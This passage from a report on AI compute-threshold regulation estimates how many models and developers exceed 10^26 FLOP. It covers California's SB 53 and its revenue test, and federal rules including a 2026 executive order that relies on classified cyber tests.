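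Even if the largest training runs had stopped growing at Grok 4's level, many more models could have crossed the threshold. Grok 4 used about five times the threshold amount of compute, so rivals could cross it with much smaller runs. More reinforcement learning could also push existing models over. GPT-5, for example, would need another 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP, or about ten days on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A rule that added up all of a model's training would then cover the updated GPT-5, but Epoch AI's forecast would not count it as a model with its own run above 10^26 FLOP.

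### How many developers could cross?

Both forecasts count models, not developers. Epoch AI left counting developers to later work, but its 2026 analysis of chips helps show which developers could have crossed the threshold. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalent chips. The last column gives the time each developer would need to reach 10^26 FLOP using a tenth of its capacity at 40 per cent utilisation.

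| Developer | Capacity, end of 2025 | Time to 10^26 with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | About 15 days |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | About 17 days |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps 1.1 million | About 27 days |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 29 days or less |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 42 to 49 days |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of the business. Even so, all five could have crossed the threshold in less than two months while using most of their chips for other work. In early 2024, a training run that size would have been a major commitment for any of them. OpenAI, for example, had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023.

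In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre where xAI trained Grok 3, one of the first models to cross the threshold. By then the site had the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about ten days at 40 per cent utilisation.

A developer with the capacity to cross the threshold didn't necessarily do so, as Meta's smaller runs in 2024 showed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents regular estimates for the same five developers, but these combine research, training and running models, so they can't be used to work out how many operations went into any one model.

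Falling costs would also put the threshold within reach of smaller companies. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million at 2024 rental prices. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, so the cost of an operation has fallen by 33 per cent a year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* assumes a slower fall of 25 per cent a year, or 10 per cent if memory is in short supply, because memory has become the main cost in AI chips.

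| Annual fall in cost | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $140 million | $63 million | $28 million | $13 million |
| 25% | $140 million | $79 million | $44 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $140 million | $113 million | $92 million | $74 million |

Actual prices won't fall this smoothly. Epoch AI reported that chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as Anthropic, OpenAI and others competed for supply. But if the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run drops to $13 million or $25 million by 2030, the threshold would no longer exclude most smaller AI companies.

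The 10^25 threshold gives a rough idea of how many developers to expect. Two years after GPT-4, it covered 26 known models from 11 developers, seven of them American. If models above 10^26 were spread across developers the same way, Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models by the start of 2027 would mean about 13 developers, eight of them American. The number could easily be lower, because a 10^26 FLOP training run takes ten times as much computation and fewer companies have reason to attempt one.

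### California's version of the threshold

California revived the 10^26 threshold on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The 2023 order left open whether to count post-training along with pretraining.

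Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which meet the compute threshold and had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The California Legislature requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they incorporate safety standards and best practices, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

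The revenue test would limit the growth in coverage that the forecasts predict. Cheaper chips may let a start-up train a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2030, but the start-up would be exempt if its revenue were below $500 million. The 2023 order had no such exemption, so the start-up would have had the same reporting duties as OpenAI.

Analysts disagreed about whether any model was above the threshold when the law passed. The Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought a few were, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other large developers would probably cross it soon. Brookings wrote that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs and that no current model met it.

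The Brookings claim is almost certainly wrong. Several orders of magnitude below 10^26 FLOP means 10^24 or less, but Meta had published figures showing that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train. xAI had also released Grok 3, which was almost certainly above the threshold, about seven months before Newsom signed the law.

Brookings nevertheless estimated that about five to eight companies were covered, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It didn't name xAI, even though the evidence of crossing the threshold is strongest for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A company can be prominent in one count and missing from another because coverage can depend on revenue as well as training compute.

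The legislature expected the definition to need revision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires an annual review of what counts as a frontier model and a large developer, and recommends that future safety laws not depend on computing power alone. The state's expert report, whose recommendations the bill was meant to carry out, gave the same advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Adding a revenue test follows that advice only in part, since revenue measures a company's size rather than what its models can do.

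New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also regulate developers of frontier models.

### What a published framework proves

California's law has given companies a reason to declare publicly that they are covered. Anthropic has published a "Compliance Framework for California SB 53", which Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* lists as a source. In early 2025, by contrast, Anthropic denied that Claude 3.7 had crossed the threshold.

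The title suggests that Anthropic regards itself as a covered developer, or expects to become one. This is some evidence that the company had trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's capacity of a million or more H100-equivalents also support this.

A compliance framework is still far from proof that a particular model crossed the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company could therefore be covered before its first run above 10^26 FLOP was finished. The law also counts later training, so a model might qualify only after several updates. A company near the threshold may also publish a framework that the law doesn't require rather than argue with the state about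 its operation count.

The absence of a framework is even weaker evidence, because a company with a model well above 10^26 FLOP has no duty to publish one if its revenue was below $500 million. A developer could settle the question by naming the covered model and giving its total training compute, but it can meet the duty to publish a safety framework without disclosing either.

### Federal rules after the 2023 order

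The Biden administration used 10^26 again in January 2025, in an export-control rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Kumar and Manning, the rule labelled models above 10^26 FLOP "controlled models" and placed requirements on them to help the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI. BIS could raise or lower the threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

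President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses classified tests of cyber capabilities instead of a FLOP figure. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly.

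Under this approach, a small model that is very good at finding software flaws could be covered, while a much larger one with weak cyber skills could be exempt. The forecasts above therefore can't predict how many models the new order will cover. Outsiders would also struggle to count them afterwards, because the tests are classified.
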